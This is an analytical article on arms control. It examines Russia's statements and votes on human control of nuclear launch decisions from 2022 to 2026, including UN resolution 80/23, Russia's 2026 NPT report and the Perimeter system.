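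In September 2024 officials from nearly 100 countries met in Seoul to discuss military AI and adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which repeats the 2022 clause almost word for word. AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China attended but did not sign. Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, had no chance to sign. The organisers had not invited it because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. The same article quotes Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology official, as saying that "all countries around the world" should sign up to human control.

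### What Biden and Xi agreed

Two months after declining to sign in Seoul, China agreed to a shorter statement. President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary included a similar statement. Sullivan said that the two countries had never made such a statement before, and that it did not come from any fear that either was about to give AI control of its weapons. He called it "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

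The Lima sentence is much narrower than the 2022 clause. The table compares both with the Seoul text and two American statements. The Trump administration made the later statement before the 2026 NPT conference.

| Text | States | Informing the decision | Taking the decision | Executing it | Ending nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Yes | Implied | Yes | Unclear |
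| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | United States | Yes | Yes, by the president | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Endorsing states, without China or Russia | Yes | Implied | Yes | Unclear |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States, China | No | Yes | No | No |
| National report, May 2026 | United States | Yes | Yes, by the president | Yes | Yes |

A state could let software assess every warning and transmit every order and still comply with the Lima statement. That may be why China could accept it. This would fit the findings of Saltini (2023), who compared the five powers for the European Leadership Network, a research group. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, she found that all five value human oversight of nuclear decisions, but that it is unclear how far they mean the same thing by it.

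The Lima statement made Russia's silence more conspicuous because it left Russia as the only one of the five powers without a public commitment on human control of nuclear weapons. That remained true until Russia's 2026 report to the NPT conference. But the statement doesn't seem to have started any negotiation that Russia could have joined. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to put the principle into practice.

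### Why Russia said nothing

Perimeter is the most obvious possible explanation for Russia's absence from the pledge. A government that has an automatic launch mode, or wants the option of one, might avoid promising human control over "executing" a nuclear decision. Saltini writes that the Cold War powers generally considered automated command viable only if human decision-makers were physically incapacitated, which is the situation Perimeter was built for. She also found Russian experts discussing AI for the "semi-automatic" transmission of launch orders.

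But the evidence that Russia stayed silent because of Perimeter is circumstantial. Saltini had to rely on experts for Russian views of AI in nuclear command, and her comparison of the five countries cites no official Russian source on the subject. The same literature shows general agreement that people should always have the central role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The available wording was also loose enough for a state with a crewed Perimeter to accept, and Russia could have made the narrow promise that Dean requested with little or no change to the system.

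Distrust of Western norms explains more of Russia's absence. The three powers had listed human control among "responsible practices" in the same document that called Russia irresponsible. Adopting the clause afterwards would have meant accepting their right to set the standard. Russia has since attacked Western terms such as "meaningful human control" in its comments to the United Nations, and in 2025 it voted against a resolution on human control of nuclear weapons. These objections came later, so they are only indirect evidence of what Russian officials thought in 2022.

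The best-documented explanation is Russia's refusal to discuss nuclear risks separately from its wider conflict with the West. On 31 July 2024, three months after Dean's appeal, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova dismissed Washington's complaint that Russia would not "decouple" arms control from the general state of relations as "either hypocritical or absurd". She said there could be no dialogue until the United States stopped trying to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Maria Zakharova's answer to a question from Rossiya Segodnya* (2024) also presents Ukraine as only one of Russia's grievances, along with NATO's expansion and the American withdrawal from earlier treaties.

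Moscow did not apply this rule consistently. In August 2022, six months into the war, it accepted language in the draft conference document committing it to negotiate a successor to New START. In 2025, with the war still going on, Putin offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but Washington did not reply. "The lack of an answer is also an answer," Ryabkov said in February 2026, according to Reuters (2026). Russia could evidently separate nuclear limits from the wider quarrel when it saw an advantage in them. A statement on human control would have satisfied an American request but offered Russia little.

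The refusal to negotiate explains only why Russia is absent from joint texts, since Russia could have issued its own statement at any time without negotiating.

Perhaps Russian officials thought they already had such a commitment. The doctrine's rule that the president decides addresses Dean's question but doesn't satisfy the 2022 clause, which also covers the warning and the launch. This explanation is a guess, though. If officials did think the doctrine was enough, they could have pointed to it in May 2024 without any disadvantage to themselves, and doing so would have embarrassed Washington a little.

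None of these theories is needed to explain Russia's absence in 2022, because Russia could not in practice have joined the paper. Over the next two years, Russia most likely saw no benefit in making a promise that Washington had requested and worded, during a war in which the United States was arming the other side. Perimeter may have added to Russia's reluctance. But Russia made a statement in its own words in 2026 with no known change to the system, which suggests that Perimeter was not the main obstacle.

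The United States could fairly easily have tested whether Russia would accept the human control clause without the condemnation of the war. Experts from the five powers were still meeting in the spring of 2024, with Russia in the chair, and Washington could have proposed the clause to them in that form. Neither the United States nor Russia has said that it did.

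## Russia's objections to United Nations texts on human control, 2024 to 2026

Russia did not publicly answer the American appeal of May 2024 for a promise that only people would decide on nuclear use. It has said much more about human control at the United Nations, though mostly about control of weapons that use artificial intelligence and without mentioning nuclear forces. It accepts that people should keep control but wants each state to decide what that control involves.

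In late 2025 Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command for similar reasons. The United States, Britain and France, which wrote the 2022 pledge that Russia had stayed out of, also voted against the resolution, so Russia's vote is less damning than it might seem.

### Control on national terms

Russia's fullest statement is its comment on a UN resolution about military AI. The date in the comment's title, 24 December 2024, is the date of the resolution. The comment itself almost certainly dates from early 2025, because the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) includes it among the views that the UN requested from states on 12 February 2025 and received by 11 April.

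In the comment, Russia calls human control "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI. It says a human operator "or the upper-level control system" should be able to step in, change how the weapon is working, or switch it off. The upper-level system could be a headquarters staffed by officers, which would keep people in control. But it could also be software, so a weapon supervised only by another machine would still meet Russia's requirement.

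Russia then lists ways of exercising control. One of them, timely intervention and deactivation, clearly takes place while the weapon is operating. Others set limits in advance on the types of target, or on how long and how widely the weapon may operate. The rest include realistic testing, trained operators, more reliable equipment, and supervision of manufacture and disposal. All of these measures are sensible, and some would make an accident less likely, but a weapon could satisfy most of them with nobody watching it in use. Poseidon would satisfy much of the list if people chose its target, tested its reactor and trained its crew, even though probably nobody could call it back.

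Some of the difficulty is linguistic. The Russian original distinguishes *kontrol*, which usually means checking or supervision, from *upravlenie*, which means steering or operating. It argues that a state can ensure human *kontrol* without relying solely on direct *upravlenie*. That is reasonable, since a commander can supervise a weapon without steering it. English uses "control" for both words, so Russia's position seems contradictory in translation. For the same reason, a Russian promise of "human control" may amount to less than an English reader expects.

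Russia is firmer about responsibility. It says that people always remain responsible for decisions to use force, and that the official who gives a weapon its task and orders its use must understand how it works. It says developers and manufacturers can be responsible too. This position identifies who is responsible but doesn't specify what the official can still do once the weapon is running, and the official who switched on Perimeter might be dead by then.

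### The quarrel over "meaningful"

Russia does not want the UN to discuss "meaningful human control", or human control that is "context-appropriate". It also rejects the idea that AI weapons should be predictable, traceable and explainable. It says such notions "generally have no legal bearing", in the UN's translation, and only politicise the discussion. Russia had already rejected "meaningful human control" in nearly the same words in a 2024 comment on autonomous weapons, before the argument over nuclear command.

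Russia argues that international humanitarian law, the rules on how wars may be fought, already applies to AI weapons, so states can deal with any concerns by obeying it. It also argues that there is no agreed definition of an AI weapon, and that a ban written before there is one might cover highly automated systems that armies already use. According to Russia, automation makes these systems accurate enough to comply with the law.

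Russia's underlying concern is who would judge whether a state meets the standards. Russia (2026) made the point most clearly in a working paper that June, complaining that standards of "responsible" use "fail to clarify who determines, and by what criteria", whether a state meets them. The complaint is fair, because the three Western powers had applied the word to themselves in 2022.

But Russia's legal objection to "meaningful human control" applies equally to "human control", which also has no agreed legal definition and which Russia uses freely. Adding "meaningful" invites the question of whether the control is good enough, and other governments might answer no. Russia is also inconsistent about "reliability". It calls the concept unsuitable for discussion, yet lists greater reliability among the ways to maintain control, and in the 2026 paper it praises AI for its "reliability, safety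 and robustness".

Russia argues in its comment that AI weapons can reduce the harm caused by an operator's mistakes, mental or physical state, or "moral, religious, ethical attitudes". Read charitably, this means that a machine won't shoot prisoners out of hatred. But moral attitudes also make people refuse bad orders, as Yarynich hoped the crew in Perimeter's bunker might, and the comment does not discuss such cases.

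### What resolution 80/23 asks of nuclear states

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025 on a resolution about AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The resulting UN General Assembly text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), better known as resolution 80/23, demands in its first paragraph that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems until all nuclear weapons have been eliminated. Its second paragraph urges nuclear states that have not yet done so to publish policies affirming that AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". They should also put those policies into practice, and may tell others how, as far as national security allows.

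The third paragraph calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and the fourth puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year.

The preamble cites the 2024 statement by China and the United States in Lima and the longer wording used by Britain and France. It urges other states to make similar declarations. Among the five NPT nuclear states, this could apply only to Russia.

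The first paragraph covers every nuclear command system, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", so it would apply to an automatic launch circuit built in the 1980s. The second covers only systems with AI. Perimeter probably has none, so the second paragraph probably would not apply to it.

The resolution does not define "human control and oversight", so Russia could argue, as with the 2022 clause, that Perimeter already complied. The resolution is also weaker than the word "demands" suggests, because the Assembly can only recommend such measures to states. Mexico assured the other delegations that the text created no new mechanism or process. Russia could have voted for it without altering any equipment, at least if Perimeter's bunker still has a crew with a real choice about whether to launch.

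### Who voted, and on what

On 31 October 2025, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The date comes from the official record, the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). Delegations explained their votes between 30 October and 3 November, so the vote is easy to misdate.

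The eight states that voted against the resolution were Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina and Burundi. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, with the Central African Republic also voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

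Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the text in committee, and the other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. No NATO member voted for it either. Russia had asked other delegations to vote no, with little success even among friendly states. Belarus, its closest ally, abstained, and Kazakhstan was one of the sponsors.

The committee voted separately on only two paragraphs, neither of which contained the demand for human control. One, in the preamble, lists ways AI can fail, including malfunction, intrusion and "hallucinations" (false outputs that AI can present as fact). The other put the subject on the next year's agenda. Russia, the United States, Britain and France opposed both. A state that objected to the alarming description of AI, or to another year of debate, could therefore have opposed the whole resolution while accepting its central demand.

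Russia can distinguish between parts of a text when it votes, as it did on a 2024 resolution about autonomous weapons. It said in its explanation of vote that it had voted against ten particular paragraphs and abstained on the others put to a separate vote (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2024).

### What Russia said about its vote

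The day before the committee voted, Russia gave two reasons for its position in a speech recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

One of Russia's objections was that states should not discuss AI in nuclear forces separately from the rest of strategic stability. It has similarly refused to discuss other nuclear risks separately from its wider conflict with the West. AI in nuclear forces is an extremely sensitive subject, and Russia wanted mainly nuclear-armed states to discuss it.

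Russia's objection contains a sound argument, because a resolution about AI, like the 2022 pledge, does nothing to reduce the fear of a decapitating strike. States with nuclear weapons also know things about their own command systems that Mexico does not. But the nuclear states were not discussing the matter among themselves, so leaving it to them would in practice have left it unaddressed. States without nuclear weapons also have a legitimate interest, since a mistaken launch would harm more than the countries that own the missiles.

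Russia's other reason was that the resolution came too early. It said that governments have no shared understanding of AI or the "related concept of human control", and that without an agreed vocabulary, any declaration or commitment would "inevitably be speculative in nature" and open to conflicting interpretations.

Russia's argument about AI does not work against the resolution's first paragraph, which covers all command systems, with or without AI. Its argument about human control is stronger, because the 2022 pledge was just as vague. But even a vague promise of human control can rule out clear violations, such as a system that launches by itself on an ordinary working day without anyone deciding to launch. Russia also made its own declaration in 2026, even though states were no closer to agreed definitions.

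India shared some of Russia's doubts. It told the committee that the resolution used concepts on which there was no common understanding, and that AI might improve nuclear command. But according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), India also said that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons, and it abstained. Russia gave no such assurance in its speech and did not refer to its own doctrine.

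### Why the authors of the 2022 pledge voted no

The United States, Britain and France gave a different reason for rejecting the resolution. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which it delivered for all three, says the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The next sentence restates their 2022 commitment, which is at least as broad as the one the resolution called for.

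Their stated reason seems too minor for a no vote. The preamble mentions benefits of AI, though mainly for verifying disarmament. Australia made much the same complaint about balance but voted in favour. Switzerland also voted in favour, though it thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan cited the need for balance and abstained.

The three governments probably objected to other parts of the resolution too, although they did not cite them when explaining their vote on this text. The resolution ties human control to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, asks nuclear states to publish more about their policies, and brings the issue back the next year. All three voted against that last provision, and the United States complained separately about having "the same contentious votes every year". Egypt, which supported the resolution, thought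 Mexico had already given up much of its ambition in order to win over the nuclear states, and regretted that they "still elected to turn their back".

China abstained on the resolution and on both paragraphs voted on separately. Its reasons for abstaining are unclear, because in its speech on 30 October it explained only its opposition to a Japanese resolution. Abstaining fits the promise it had made in Lima, which was narrower than the resolution.

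On 1 December the Assembly also voted on resolutions on military AI in general and on autonomous weapons. The table compares how the five powers voted on all three resolutions. The press summary does not list the abstentions on the nuclear command resolution, so for China the table gives its committee vote on that resolution.

| State | AI in nuclear command | Military AI in general | Autonomous weapons |
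|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| United States | Against | Against | Against |
| Britain | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| France | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| China | Abstained (in committee) | Neither opposed nor abstained | Abstained |

Britain and France broke with the majority only when the text concerned nuclear weapons. Russia opposed all three resolutions, as did the United States, Israel and North Korea. Russia's vote on nuclear command therefore looks more like part of a general resistance to UN texts on military AI than an effort to protect Perimeter.

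### How much the vote reveals

Russia's no vote is weak evidence that it wants to keep the option of launching without a human decision, because three of the four NPT nuclear states that had already promised human control in some form also voted no. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Russia wants this option, and that any state wanting it would certainly vote no. If states that don't want it vote no about three times in four, Russia's vote should raise the observer's estimate only to 25 percent. The exact figure means little, since four states are a tiny sample and three of them acted together.

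The vote shows that Russia was unwilling to let the Assembly set even a vague, non-binding standard for its nuclear command system. It also shows that Russia would accept the bad publicity, although other states voted the same way. It does not show that Russia has an automatic launch system or that it rejects human control.

Russia's speech gave no assurance, while the Western powers and India all gave one, so the omission is somewhat better evidence than Russia's vote. But it may reflect only a habit of saying as little as possible about nuclear command. A yes vote would also have proved little, because nobody could have checked whether Russia complied.

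Supporters of the resolution valued it mainly as a beginning. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a report by the disarmament campaigners Reaching Critical Will, calls it "an important step". *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes a cautious move held back by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. The voting record supports ORF's more reserved view. No nuclear-armed state voted for this text on nuclear command, so it can influence those states only by embarrassing them, and Russia's no vote is less embarrassing because eight other states also voted no.

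### The talks of 2026

On 13 April 2026 Konstantin Vorontsov, a Foreign Ministry arms control official, told the UN Disarmament Commission that Russia would attend informal consultations on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June, although it had opposed the Assembly's general resolution on military AI, which ordered them. Vorontsov wanted the meeting to concentrate on how the UN should organise a discussion and to leave substance aside.

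Russia's working paper for the consultations was milder in tone than its earlier comment. Russia now did "not object" in general to a multilateral dialogue on military AI, or to looking at the risks along with the benefits. It proposed discussing definitions, voluntary exchanges of information and "the issue of autonomy in the use of force". It still held that even starting to discuss restrictions or prohibitions would be premature until states agreed on a "basic language".

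The paper cites dozens of paragraphs from the Secretary-General's report on military AI, but not the one in which several states stressed the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. This is consistent with Russia's view that nuclear matters should be handled among nuclear states, but it made the paper the third long statement on human control that did not mention nuclear weapons, for which such control matters most.

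Resolution 80/23 put AI in nuclear command back on the Assembly's agenda for the autumn of 2026. Russia had voted against that provision, and its statements of April and June gave no sign that it had dropped its objections.

The talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for much longer, in a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. The group's mandate was due to end in 2026, and the convention's members were to discuss the next steps at a conference that November. In its December 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, the Assembly had urged them to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement, "with a view to future negotiations".

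Vorontsov said in April that Russia wanted the group to continue under a new mandate, and the working paper repeated this in June. But Russia did not want the talks to produce new law. Vorontsov saw no convincing grounds for any new restriction or prohibition on AI weapons, or for revising humanitarian law to address them.

Russia praises the group for including the main countries that develop such weapons and for deciding by consensus, which gives every member a veto. Russia also wants states to agree on definitions before they discuss limits. This order strengthens the veto, because any state can hold up the limits by rejecting the definitions. Russia's conditions for a definition are hard to meet. A definition should describe particular types of weapon but also allow for future ones, make sense to engineers, lawyers and ethicists, and never be read as limiting technical progress.

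The argument against a treaty without the main developers is that it might bind only states that were never going to build the weapons. Russia stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and in December 2025 it cast the only vote against a resolution promoting that treaty, which 159 states supported. The ban has not constrained Russia directly, though campaigners can reply that it made many other armies less willing to use mines. A group that works by consensus keeps Russia in the talks but also lets it prevent the other states from concluding them.

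### Does one principle cover both kinds of weapon?

Russia takes similar positions on nuclear and conventional weapons. In October 2025 it objected that states had no agreed language for AI in nuclear command, and in June 2026 it made much the same objection about AI weapons in general. It opposes UN standards in both areas and wants to settle the issues in small or consensus-based groups where other states cannot outvote it. On AI weapons, it says openly that the "specific forms" of human control "are laid down by States at the national level".

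The working paper offers Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions as a legal model. The article requires each state to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but it does not say how to carry out the check or require states to publish the results. Russia calls this "a flexible and effective approach". If the same approach were applied to human control, each government would set its own standard, judge whether it met that standard, and be free to keep the result private.

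Russia has listed methods of control for AI weapons, but by June 2026 it had offered the UN no such list for nuclear weapons. It has also accepted some common language on AI weapons, and it says its laws fully reflect the guiding principles on autonomous weapons that the convention's members adopted by consensus in 2019.

Russia also does not apply the principle to everything. In the same April speech, Vorontsov called for a legally binding treaty against weapons in outer space and for binding, effectively verified rules on biological weapons. He also promoted a Russian initiative under which states promise not to be the first to put weapons in space. Thirty-seven countries have joined it, although governments have never agreed on what counts as a space weapon. If a promise about human control is speculative until everybody has defined the terms, the space promise should be considered speculative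 too.

Russia sometimes supports an international commitment even when a definition is missing. It supports some in areas where it fears what the United States might do, such as placing missile interceptors in orbit under the Golden Dome project. It insists on definitions first when a rule would invite others to judge Russia's own forces. Other great powers behave in much the same way, and the United States voted against the 2025 resolution on preventing an arms race in space. Russia is therefore much more likely to make a promise about human control in its own words than to accept a definition written by others.

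## Russia's 2026 statement on human involvement in nuclear decisions

Russia made such a promise in March 2026, when it wrote in its national report for that year's NPT review conference that human involvement and judgment are decisive in the field of nuclear weapons and that technological progress has not changed this. Russia chose the wording itself and offered no way to verify the promise.

Poseidon is consistent with the statement, and so is Perimeter if a crew staffs its bunker. A fully automatic Perimeter would be consistent with it only if switching the system on in advance counts as human judgment, which is doubtful.

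### One sentence in two translations

In 2010 the NPT's members called on one another to report on how they carry out the treaty, and on the five nuclear states in particular to report on disarmament. Russia published an advance version of its latest report on 2 March 2026, according to *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), written for the European Leadership Network by the former Russian diplomat Nikolai Sokov. Much of the report repeats older policy papers, but *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a Strategic Simplicity newsletter article, highlights one passage.

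The passage first restates that, under Russia's military doctrine and nuclear deterrence policy, the president decides on nuclear use. The next sentence is new and circulates in two English versions.

| Part of the passage | Arms Control Association | Strategic Simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| The role of people | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | "decisive human involvement and judgment" |
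| Where this applies | "in the field of nuclear weapons" | "in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| The role of the top leadership | "strict oversight" | "strict control" |
| For how long | "on an ongoing basis" | "on an ongoing basis" |
| Technology | Not quoted | The approach "remains an absolute constant" despite technological progress |

The Arms Control Association labels its version an unofficial machine translation, while Strategic Simplicity does not name a translator. The only important difference is that one version uses "oversight" where the other uses "control". Both words probably translate *kontrol*. If so, "oversight" is closer to the Russian, and Russia is claiming only that its leaders supervise the nuclear forces.

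The phrase "in the field of nuclear weapons" is broad enough to include storage and transport as well as use. It also leaves room for steps in which people do not play the decisive role, even if they play it in the field as a whole. A hospital could truthfully claim that doctors play the decisive role in surgery even if a machine regulates the anaesthetic.

### Why it looked new

Strategic Simplicity wrote that Russia had not made such a statement before, "to my knowledge". The newsletter called the passage encouraging, even though it is strongly sympathetic to NATO and scathing about most of the Russian report.

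Other evidence supports the claim that this was Russia's first such statement. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association listed what each nuclear state had said about human control. The list's only earlier entry for Russia is the comment to the United Nations on weapons that use AI, which does not mention nuclear forces. Russia also gave no assurance about its own practice when it explained its opposition to resolution 80/23 in October 2025, though that was an obvious chance to do so. Still, an earlier statement, perhaps in an interview, could have been overlooked.

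The 2026 report goes only slightly beyond Russia's doctrine, under which a human, the president, already decided on nuclear use. The report also claims that people exercise judgment in nuclear matters generally, and that new technology does not change this.

With Russia's statement, all five NPT nuclear states had publicly endorsed human control in some form. The Arms Control Association calls this a "broad but loose consensus", and the wordings vary considerably. China wrote in a November 2025 white paper that people must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control, "to prevent unauthorized actions". That purpose suggests a worry about weapons being used without the leadership's permission, which is a different problem from a machine launching them with that permission.

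Russia may have included the sentence to please states without nuclear weapons. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, had asked in a working paper for language on the subject, and so had Brazil. Sokov expected Moscow to use the conference to win support among such countries. But if that was the aim, Russia did little to publicize the statement, which the head of its delegation then left out of his two main speeches.

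### The wordings compared

The American national report is the closest counterpart to Russia's. The Arms Control Association says it came out before the conference, which opened on 27 April, but dates it to May 2026, so it must have appeared slightly after the opening. In it, the United States promises "in all cases" to keep a human "in the loop" when informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

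| | Russia's report, 2026 | 2022 pledge | US report, May 2026 | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The whole nuclear field, without listing any steps | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end use | All nuclear command systems, with a separate paragraph on AI |
| Is AI named? | No, only technological progress | No | Not in this clause | Yes |
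| Present or future? | Describes present practice and calls it constant | Promises to maintain existing policy | Promises to retain existing policy | Asks states to maintain control until nuclear weapons are eliminated |
| Can outsiders check? | No | No | No | No, though states may describe what they do |

The most important difference is that Russia's statement lacks the word "all". Under the 2022 pledge and the American report, a government breaks its word if it removes people from a single critical step. Russia could automate one or more steps and still maintain that people were decisive overall. Its statement also does not mention ending nuclear use.

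Russia's wording is stricter in one respect, because it includes "judgment", which has no equivalent in the 2022 clause or the American one. Judgment requires more than "involvement". Podvig's officer, who turns the key when a red light comes on, is involved but exercises little judgment.

None of the four is a treaty. A public declaration can sometimes bind a government under international law. In 1974 the International Court of Justice found that France had bound itself to stop atmospheric nuclear tests by announcing that it would, but the court required a clear intention to be bound. The 2022 pledge is at least phrased as a promise. Russia's 2026 statement describes its existing practice as constant, in a report about past conduct, so a lawyer would struggle to show that Russia intended to bind itself.

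The United States has gone further in law. In the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress declared it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. That phrase is clearer than "control" because it requires a person to act. Another Congress could change the law, but only openly, whereas Russia could abandon its practice without telling anyone.

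### Perimeter and Poseidon under each wording

The table applies the wordings to three cases. Russia has accepted only the first wording, so the other rows show what it would commit to if it adopted the other wordings. Resolution 80/23 has two rows because its paragraph on command systems in general and its paragraph on AI give different results.

| Wording | Perimeter with a bunker crew that decides | Fully automatic Perimeter | Poseidon launched on the president's order, beyond recall |
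|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's report | Meets it | Doubtful, since a person is involved but a machine judges whether an attack has happened | Meets it |
| 2022 pledge | Probably meets it on executing, too vague on informing | Breaks it | Meets it at launch, too vague on recall |
| US report | Probably meets it, if the wording still applies once the president is dead | Breaks it | Meets it at launch, too vague on ending use |
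| Resolution 80/23, all command systems | Probably meets it | Breaks it | Meets it, as the paragraph does not cover weapons after launch |
| Resolution 80/23, AI | Meets it | Meets it if the system contains no AI | Meets it |

The crewed version of Perimeter fits the commitments well because a person must act before any missile launches. The 2022 pledge is the hardest for it to meet, because the command rockets and silo equipment carry out every step after the crew's decision. If the pledge requires separate human control of each critical action, Perimeter doesn't meet it. But any ballistic missile steers itself after leaving the silo, so the three governments must have meant that control over the start of an automated sequence counts as control over the rest. It is less clear who controls the "informing" of the decision, because the crew must rely on sensors to know that nuclear weapons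 have exploded.

The American wording covers "the President's decisions", which arguably excludes a decision made by a crew that has lost contact with the president.

Russia has a similar problem with its own report. To show that it has not handed over the nuclear weapons it deployed in Belarus, Russia states that control over its weapons is "centralized in all cases and on a permanent basis" and "not transferred to anyone", as quoted in Strategic Simplicity. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Perimeter, which was built to give launch authority to a few officers in a bunker. Russia could reply that the sentence is about foreign governments, and that its own officers in a national command post are part of its centralized control. That reading is reasonable, but it makes "in all cases" much narrower than the words suggest.

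A fully automatic Perimeter would break the 2022 pledge and the American promise, because nobody would act between the sensor reading and the launch. It would also violate the General Assembly's demand for control and oversight of every command system, because nobody would be left to oversee it by the time it launched. It would comply with the Assembly's paragraph on AI if it contained no AI, although AI software doing the same job would not.

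Russia writes that the president decides on nuclear use. The automatic version of Perimeter fits that sentence better than the crewed version, because with no crew in the bunker, only the president decides.

Poseidon meets all of the wordings at launch, assuming that a submarine crew fires it on the president's order, but the wordings barely cover the days that follow. The American promise to keep a person in the loop for decisions to "terminate" nuclear use comes closest, but it can't require that weapons be recallable, because America's own ballistic missiles aren't. It presumably means that a person decides when to stop firing, which would not stop a Poseidon already on its way.

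### Does switching a system on count as deciding?

If a Russian president switches Perimeter to automatic mode, and three days later the sensors register nuclear explosions, the links to Moscow fail and the missiles launch, it is unclear whether a human decided to use nuclear weapons.

There is a good case for saying yes. People make conditional decisions all the time, and a will expresses the wishes of the person who made it even though a solicitor carries it out. The president knew what the machine would do and under what conditions, and he would be responsible for the result. In 1971 the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun to fire at intruders in an empty farmhouse, although neither of them was there when it shot a trespasser in the leg. Russia's comments on AI weapons rely heavily on this kind of responsibility.

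But a person can be responsible for a launch without controlling it. A rigged shotgun is dangerous because it fires at thieves and neighbours alike, and the owner is to blame partly because he gave up the chance to look. A president who orders a missile launch after a warning has judged, rightly or wrongly, that an attack is under way. The president in the example has judged only that an attack might come, and he relies on the machine to detect whether it has.

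He can still switch the system off on Tuesday or Wednesday, as long as his communication links work. He loses that control if the links fail, and their failure is also one of the conditions for the launch. This is hard to reconcile with the government's claim to ensure human judgment "on an ongoing basis".

How much of the judgment he makes himself also depends on when he switches the system on. He would have made nearly all of it if he waited until satellites and radars had both confirmed hundreds of missiles, minutes before they landed, but very little if he switched it on at the start of a tense fortnight. The four texts do not distinguish between these cases.

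Switching Perimeter on is therefore a human decision to adopt a rule for launching, not a human judgment that the time to launch has come. On the most natural reading of Russia's statement, an automatic Perimeter would meet the standard of human "involvement" but not of human "judgment". The wording is loose enough that Moscow could still argue that people remain decisive "in the field of nuclear weapons" as a whole. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) notes that states have no agreed definition of "human control" or "human-in-the-loop" that would settle the argument.

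For the same reason, the statement is poor evidence about which version of Perimeter Russia has. By calling its approach "an absolute constant", Russia implies that it never removed people from the decision. That could mean that the automatic mode has never been used, or that Russian officials think the switch provides enough human involvement.

### Human control disappears from the draft

The conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Andrey Belousov, the head of the Russian delegation, spoke in the general debate on 29 April. In his *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2026), he read out a greeting from Putin and referred delegates to the national report for details of what Russia had done under the treaty. He did not mention AI or human control in that speech or in his 5 May address to the committee on disarmament.

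The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did take up the subject. His initial draft of a final document referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. His third version, Rev.2, called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control", according to *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026). "At all times" would have conflicted with an automatic Perimeter more than any of the four wordings in the table, because the system is meant for when Russia's leaders have lost control.

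On 21 May, a day before the conference ended, Viet circulated a draft that replaced the human control language with a reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies", in a longer list of topics for reducing risk. The human control language was also absent from the last draft, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

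Who wanted it removed has not been made public. Elbahtimy thinks the cut would ease objections from states reluctant to accept limits on military AI, but he doesn't name any. Russia is an obvious candidate, though the United States, Britain and France had also voted against resolution 80/23. Perhaps nobody argued hard over it. Viet was cutting the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45, and he also removed much else, including references to New START and to keeping weapons at the lowest feasible level of alert.

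Two other disputes affected whether anyone could question Russia about its statement. On 18 May Russia objected to a paragraph that tied the principles of irreversibility, verifiability and transparency to nuclear disarmament. The automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), records Russia's proposal to apply them to all obligations under the treaty and to delete the mention of disarmament-related "commitments". Russia's objection had some merit, since states without nuclear weapons have treaty obligations too. But the change would also have stopped the paragraph from covering political promises, such as a promise of human control.

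The other dispute was about the national reports. In the version of 21 May, Viet proposed that future review conferences hold a session on each of the five nuclear states' reports, with the UN's disarmament office collecting questions in advance. Any member could then have asked Russia what "decisive" meant and whether it applied to Perimeter. Russia would have had to answer in front of the other members, though its answer might have been empty.

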